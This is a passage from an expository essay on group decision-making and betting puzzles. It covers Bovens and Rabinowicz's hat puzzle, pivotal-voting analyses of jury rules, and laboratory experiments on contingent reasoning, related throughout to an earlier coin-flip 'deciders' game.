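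Carl Shulman suggested that a person who updates but still keeps the pledge might be like someone who calls himself a Democrat but opposes every Democratic policy. The comparison would be fair if Ruth's credence of 0.9 never affected what she did. But she would still use it to bet privately on the coin, and to choose her answer if she had to hold the other deciders' answers fixed.

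## The same problem in group bets and jury votes

A player can be 90% confident of tails and still have good reason not to stake the charity's money on it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a similar gap between belief and action eight years before Yudkowsky's dilemma. Bovens recalls in *Four brides for twelve brothers* (2006) that he sent Rabinowicz a newspaper article about a hat puzzle in April 2001, and that Rabinowicz replied with a variant in which a bookmaker seems certain to take money from a group of perfectly rational people.

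### Three hats and two bets

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, describe three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, who want their group to win as much as possible. In the dark, each puts on a hat that is equally likely to be black or white. Of the eight equally likely combinations, two have three matching hats and six are mixed, so each player starts with a credence of 3/4 that the hats are mixed.

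When the light goes on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. If the hats are mixed, only the player with the odd hat sees two of the same colour. The other two see one of each, so they know the hats are mixed. If all three hats match, everyone sees two of the same colour. If Alice sees two black hats, whether the hats are mixed depends only on her own hat, so her credence that they are mixed falls to 1/2.

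A bookmaker deals with the players twice, as they all know in advance:

- Before the light goes on, he sells one of them a bet for $3 that pays $4 if the hats are mixed.
- Afterwards, he offers to buy a bet of the same kind from one of them for $2. If several players volunteer, he picks one at random.

The first price is fair at a credence of 3/4 and the second at a credence of 1/2. Somebody always sees two matching hats, so the second price always looks fair to at least one player. If the group makes both deals, it pays $3 and receives $2, and the two $4 payments cancel if the hats are mixed, so it loses $1 whatever the colours are.

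Seeing two matching hats works like hearing from the organiser that one is a decider. It happens to one player if the hats are mixed and to all three if they match, so it is evidence for a match:

P(mixed | Alice sees two matching hats) = (3/4 × 1/3) / (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2

Alice's update is sound. Half the time she sees two different hats and her credence rises to 1, and the other half it falls to 1/2, so it averages 3/4. But the group can predict that someone's credence will fall to 1/2, and the bookmaker waits for that person. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on hats*, trace the trap to violations of what they call the Group-Reflection Principle, a principle they find highly counterintuitive unless it is restricted. The players are right to keep their credence at 3/4 before the light goes on, although they know that one of them will soon be at 1/2.

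Bovens also tells the story without hats. Each of four sisters has three brothers as suitors, and each sister draws a ball from an urn with three white balls and one black. A sister who draws a white ball will marry her suitors, and she writes "yes" to two of them and "maybe" to the third. The sister who draws the black ball will refuse hers and writes "maybe" to all three. A brother who reads "maybe" lowers his credence in the wedding from 3/4 to 1/2, and the sisters' mother gains a coin from each family with the same two bets. This version is closer to the coin-flip game because someone sends the messages by a rule that everyone knows.

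### Why nobody should sell the second bet

The bookmaker's plan fails because a player who sees two matching hats should refuse the second deal. To show this, Bovens and Rabinowicz treat it as a game. Suppose Bob and Carol would each offer to sell with probability p if they saw two matching hats. Alice sees two matching hats and compares her options:

- If she offers, the deal is certain to go ahead. The group loses $2 if the hats are mixed and gains $2 if they match, so offering is worth $0.
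- If she stays back, the deal goes ahead only if the hats match and Bob or Carol offers. The group then gains $2, so staying back is worth ½ × $2 × [1 − (1−p)²] = 2p − p² dollars.

Staying back is better for every p above zero and equally good at zero. If the others would certainly offer, it is worth $1. This is because the others will sell the bet without her if the hats match, but if the hats are mixed, she is the only one who would offer, so she can save the group $2 by staying back.

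Alice's refusal is therefore safer than Ruth's "nay". Ruth's "nay" is the better answer only if the other deciders are unlikely enough to say "yea", whereas offering is never the better choice for Alice, whatever she believes about Bob and Carol. If she is sure that both will refuse, offering and refusing are equally good for her, but any chance that one of them offers by mistake makes refusing better.

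Bovens and Rabinowicz also explain why Alice's credence is the wrong guide to the price. Suppose everyone who sees two matching hats offers to sell. If the hats are mixed, Alice is the only volunteer and certainly gets the bet. If they match, she competes with two others and gets it one time in three. Getting the bet would then be evidence that the hats are mixed:

P(mixed | Alice gets the bet) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

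At that probability, she should expect to pay out $3 on a bet she sold for $2. So if the players set their prices by their credences, they have reason to stop doing so. Once they all refuse to price this way, the effect disappears, because a lone volunteer gets the bet whatever the colours are.

For someone who cares about the group's total, even 3/4 is too low a probability that the hats are mixed. When the hats match and Alice gets the bet, the group would have sold it anyway, so her offer changes the group's result only if the hats are mixed. Given that her offer makes a difference, the probability that they are mixed is 1.

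### A better price

If all three players plan to sell whenever they see two matching hats, the second deal loses $1 on average (3/4 × −$2 + 1/4 × $2). A player who has seen the hats and makes a linked choice expects $0 from selling and $0 from refusing, so she is indifferent at a price of $2. Her plan and her choice would fully conflict only if the offer were slightly better.

Bovens and Rabinowicz supply one. The bookmaker now pays $8/3, or about $2.67, for the second bet. He still makes a sure 33 cents if the group accepts both deals. The group gains $8/3 on the second deal if the hats match and loses $4/3 if they are mixed. Before the light goes on, the plan to sell is worth

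1/4 × $8/3 − 3/4 × $4/3 = −$1/3

whereas a player who sees two matching hats and expects the deal to go ahead calculates

1/2 × $8/3 − 1/2 × $4/3 = $2/3

Refusing pays $0, which is between the two figures, just as $700 is between $550 and $910. Three players who updated and made linked choices would sell the bet and lose 33 cents every round.

Players who choose independently avoid the sure loss, but they no longer refuse outright. If nobody else would offer, Alice should, since $2/3 is better than nothing. If both of the others would offer, she should stay back, because she then expects $4/3 instead of $2/3. There is an equilibrium in which one designated player offers and the others don't. The players need to talk beforehand to reach it. There is another in which each of them offers with the same probability p, which has to make Alice indifferent:

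$2/3 = $4/3 × (2p − p²), so p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293

| Rule for players who see two matching hats | Value before the light goes on | Type of chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offers | −$0.33 | naive |
| Everyone offers with probability 0.293 | $0.138 | sophisticated |
| One designated player offers | $0.33 | resolute |

The designated player does well because she always makes the good deal and usually avoids the bad one. She sees two matching hats whenever all three match, but only one time in three when they are mixed, because then only one of the three players sees a matching pair. An appointed refuser beat private dice in Neal's reversed marble game for a similar reason. The dice are still the best rule that treats all three players alike, whereas the ten players' randomised equilibrium is the worst shared policy they could choose.

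The last column gives Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison with naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. A naive player ignores the other players' choices, as a naive chooser ignores her own later ones. Designating a seller resembles resolute choice because both coordinate several decisions in advance. The randomising players treat one another as beyond their control, as a sophisticated chooser treats her later self.

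After a referee questioned the comparison, they agreed that it was imperfect. Alice has to predict Bob while he is predicting her, which is circular. A sophisticated chooser can avoid this circularity by starting from her last decision and working back, unless her later self has to guess what her earlier self did.

"Resolute" is also a poor description of the designated player. When she sees two matching hats, offering is worth $2/3 to the group and staying back is worth nothing, so she wants to offer, as agreed. The others trust her to offer, so they want to stay back. The players have to meet to set up this plan, but they don't need resolve to carry it out. Ruth does need resolve if she thinks the other deciders will answer as she does. The designated player's different role also weakens any link between her choice and the others'. The ten players in Ruth's game can't easily create such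 a role, because a tails donation requires all nine deciders to agree.

### What the bookmaker really offers

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *The puzzle of the hats*, denies that credences and betting prices differ here. In his view, Bovens and Rabinowicz have misdescribed the bets. The bookmaker asks every player whether they would like to deal, but he deals with only one of them. His offer to Alice is therefore a conditional bet, which takes effect only if he picks her.

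This doesn't affect whether the first bet is fairly priced. Everyone volunteers, so Alice's chance of being picked is one third whatever the colours are. Her expected gain of 1/4 × $1 equals her expected loss of 1/12 × $3.

For the second bet at the original price of $2, her chance of being picked depends on the colours. If the hats are mixed, which has probability 1/2, the bookmaker is certain to pick her and she loses $2. If they match, he picks her one time in three and she gains $2:

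1/2 × −$2 + 1/6 × $2 = −$2/3

So she should refuse, and using her credence of 1/2 in the normal way leads her to do so. Schwarz adds that the sure loss would disappear if everyone who said "yes" got the bet. The three players together would then gain $1 if the hats were mixed and lose $3 if they matched. Mixed hats are three times as likely, so the players would break even on average.

Bostrom's division of credit, which seemed artificial in the ten-player game, also gives Schwarz's figure of −$2/3. The plan to sell has a value of −$1 before the light goes on, and an average of 1.5 players see two matching hats, so dividing the value by the number of players gives −$2/3. Here the bookmaker's random pick gives Alice a real share, provided she counts only her own winnings.

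If she counts the group's winnings, as the puzzle asks, her offer costs $1 on average when the others also offer. She should refuse either way, and *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009), an earlier chapter by Rabinowicz and Bovens, reaches the same conclusion both for players who care only about their own money and for those who care about the group's.

Schwarz is right that saying "yes" to the bookmaker is not the same as selling him a bet. But his figure of −$2/3 assumes that Bob and Carol would volunteer too. If they wouldn't, the bookmaker would be certain to pick Alice, and the offer would be worth $0 to her. The value of the bet as he describes it therefore still depends on what the others will do, which the equilibrium analysis was meant to determine.

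Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) had already argued in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that someone with a credence of 1/2 should accept an even bet only under certain conditions. Suppose a bet on heads costs $1 and pays $2. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has swapped your notes and the bookmaker's for forgeries that neither of you can detect. Your credence in heads is 1/2, but you should refuse the bet because you would lose real money on tails and win only fake money on heads.

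They use such cases to defend the halfer in the Sleeping Beauty problem against Hitchcock's Dutch book. They argue that Beauty can keep a credence of 1/2 in heads while betting as if it were 1/3. Bovens and Rabinowicz object that this conflates two ways in which a bet can depend on the coin. In the forgery case, the coin determines whether you have a real bet. In Sleeping Beauty, every bet Beauty seems to get is real, and the coin affects only how many she gets. That number matters to her present choice only under evidential decision theory. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that an evidential thirder would bet as if heads had a probability of 1/5, which exposes her to a sure loss like the one in Briggs's Dutch book.

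If the other deciders would say "yea", Ruth's "yea" takes effect whether the coin landed heads or tails, and only the number of deciders differs. In this respect, she is like Beauty and unlike Alice. Nothing like the bookmaker's random pick lowers her probability of 0.9, so her reason for not acting on it must come from the link between the deciders or from what she expects them to say.

Others disagree about how similar these cases are. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, although they also have doubts about Hitchcock's argument and replace it with a new Dutch book. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, explains both Sleeping Beauty and the hats by people's uncertainty about where they are within a possible world. This explanation fits Beauty, who doesn't know what day it is, but is harder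 to accept for Alice, who knows which player she is and is unsure only of the colour of her hat.

### Votes that matter only sometimes

A reader of Schwarz's post recognised the second bet as a case of the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is often too high. A careful bidder therefore estimates the object's value on the assumption that she has won. The same reasoning applies to voting, since a vote affects the result only if the other votes leave it open. Economists call a vote in that position pivotal.

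In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used this idea to criticise unanimous jury verdicts. In a small example, three jurors try a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately forms an impression that is right two times in three. They convict only if all three vote "guilty", and they consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

A juror with an impression of innocence has a credence of 1/3 in guilt. But her vote matters only if the other two both vote "guilty". If they vote according to their impressions, there are then two impressions of guilt against her one of innocence:

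P(guilty | two for guilt, one for innocence) = (4/27) / (4/27 + 2/27) = 2/3

So she should vote "guilty", against her own impression. But if all the jurors reason like this, they always vote "guilty", and their votes carry no information. Her credence in guilt, given that her vote matters, then falls back to 1/3, and she should vote "innocent". In the equilibrium between these extremes, a juror with an impression of innocence votes "guilty" about 32% of the time.

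The jury then reaches the right verdict in about 65% of cases, compared with 63% if everyone follows their impression. Assigning jurors different roles again works better than having them roll private dice. If one juror always votes "guilty" and the other two follow their impressions, the jury is right in 67% of cases. A majority vote among jurors who all follow their impressions would be right in 74%.

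Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as juries grow, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes to convict, except unanimity. They also gave an example in which strategic jurors convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

In an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, members of an expedition vote on whether a forest has okapis, which are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else. The group will receive research money if a majority votes "yes". The vote of a member who saw nothing affects the result only if the others are evenly split, and in that case many of them think they saw an okapi, so she should lean towards "yes". But if everyone who saw nothing votes "yes", the group will vote "yes" whether or not the forest has okapis. The group can either accept some randomising in how members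 vote, or require fewer "yes" votes so that members can simply report what they saw.

The bookmaker's rule has the same defect as the expedition's. If he dealt only when all three players offered, Alice could safely offer whenever she saw two matching hats, because the other two would refuse if the hats were mixed. At the original price, the second deal would then earn the group an average of 50 cents a round.

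### How these games differ from the deciders' game

The ten players' conflict can also arise in a jury. For example, a jury might keep the unanimity rule but lose 3 points for a wrongful acquittal and 2 for a wrongful conviction, so that the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more than 40% likely. This standard is low for a court but reasonable for a committee deciding whether to recall a dangerous product. The jurors consider two pledges, "always vote guilty" and "vote by your impression".

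The pledges lead to different verdicts only if at least one juror has an impression of innocence. The probability of that is 19/27 if the defendant is guilty and 26/27 if he is innocent, so guilt is then 42% likely, and "always vote guilty" is the better pledge. But a juror with an impression of innocence is only 33% confident of guilt, so she wants to acquit. On average, one juror has such an impression if the defendant is guilty, and two do if he is innocent. Her credence reflects that difference, just as Ruth's reflects the number of deciders, but the jury gives only one verdict.

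The next table compares what happens when players depart from a pledge in the three games. In the jury, departing means voting by one's impression. The values are averages before anyone receives evidence.

| Pledge | Everyone keeps it | One player departs | Everyone departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten players: say "nay" | $700 | $355 | $550 |
| Hats at $8/3: never sell | $0 | $0.33 | −$0.33 |
| Jury: always vote "guilty" | −1.00 | −0.83 | −1.09 |

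In all three games, the group does worse if everyone departs from the pledge than if nobody does. A lone departure hurts the group only in the ten-player game, where one "yea" among eight "nays" destroys the whole donation. Alice can help her group by being the only one to act on her evidence, and so can a single juror. Trusting the others to keep the pledge therefore gives Ruth a reason to keep it too, but gives Alice and the juror a reason to break theirs.

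The logic of pivotal votes also helps Ruth less, because it changes her credence only if the other deciders might disagree. If they would all say "nay", or all say "yea", her answer matters whether the coin lands heads or tails, and her credence in tails, given that it matters, stays at 0.9. Suppose instead that each of them chose an answer by tossing a coin of their own. If the game's coin landed tails, all eight would give the same answer less than 1% of the time, whereas if it landed heads, Ruth's answer would still be the only one. Given that her answer mattered, the probability of tails would be about 7%. This is why "nay" was the better answer for a decider who thought the others were wavering.

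Jurors can also learn from one another's votes, because each has a different impression. The deciders all hear the same message, so Ruth could learn about the coin only from the fact that Tom had to answer, not from what he answered.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on juries seemed at first to show that people do consider when their votes matter. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people vote under a majority or a unanimity rule, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

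People may vote against their own evidence without having thought about being pivotal. Under a unanimity rule, for example, some may vote to convict because they don't want to make the final decision. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. A computer draws one ball from an urn of ten red and blue balls. The subject knows how many there are of each colour but doesn't see the draw. She votes "red" or "blue" along with two computers that have that information, and earns $2 if the majority names the right colour.

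She also knows the computers' rule. If the ball is red, both vote "red". If it is blue, each votes "blue" with a stated probability and "red" otherwise. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. She should therefore always vote "blue", even if nine of the ten balls are red.

If the urn has seven red balls and the computers vote "blue" 90% of the time when the ball is blue, voting "blue" instead of "red" raises her overall chance of winning from 94.3% to 99.7%. When the ball is red, the majority is right however she votes. When it is blue, the majority is right 99% of the time if she votes "blue" and 81% of the time if she votes "red".

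Most subjects did not work this out. By the fortieth round, only 19% of the 60 who got no feedback between rounds were voting correctly, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result after every round. Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the urn, voted for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, or switched between the two.

The researchers then gave hints, such as asking how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed. Half of the 76 subjects who hadn't yet found the right strategy answered correctly, but only one of those 38 began to vote accordingly. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among subjects without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it.

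Another 58 subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. After 45 rounds, 78% of them gave correct advice on how to vote when the computers had disagreed. They did so even though they too had learned how rarely their votes mattered, so the small stakes can't explain the earlier failures. The researchers later asked the same people to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. This required them to imagine a disagreement, and only 21% gave the right advice.

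In a third version with 61 subjects, the computers' votes didn't depend on the colour of the ball, but the rules still made one answer best. About 64% failed to find it by the fortieth round. The published article, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), reports that between 50% and 80% of voters were mistaken, depending on feedback.

Bidders make a similar mistake. Esponda and Vespa describe an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin in which a subject makes an offer for a card drawn from a hundred, half worth 20 and half worth 119. If the offer is at least the card's value, the subject pays the offer and receives one and a half times the card's value. An offer of 20 gains 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. An offer of 119 gains 59.5 half the time but loses 89 the other half, for an average loss of 14.75. About half the subjects offered 119.

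Later work partly supports and partly limits this explanation. Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics* found that in several variations on the jury game, many subjects acted as if they understood when their votes mattered, but in another variation they largely failed to do so. Esponda and Vespa's *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2024) compared the usual presentation of several classic problems with a "contingent" one. It attributes a large part of the anomalies, including overbidding in auctions, to differences between people's choices in the two versions.

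These experiments test only part of Ruth's problem. They don't test linked choice, because a subject who votes with two programmed computers has no reason to think that their answers will change with hers. The results do suggest that many deciders would use their credence in tails to choose an answer without considering what the others would say.

People may also have trouble at the planning stage. A Bayesian who asks before the flip what she would believe as a decider gets 0.9 for tails, the same credence she has after the organiser speaks to her. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) tests whether people's beliefs agree in this way. A later version of the paper reports that people see less information in a hypothetical signal than in one they have received. Players with that tendency could pledge "nay" without realising how confident of tails they would be once they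 had to answer.
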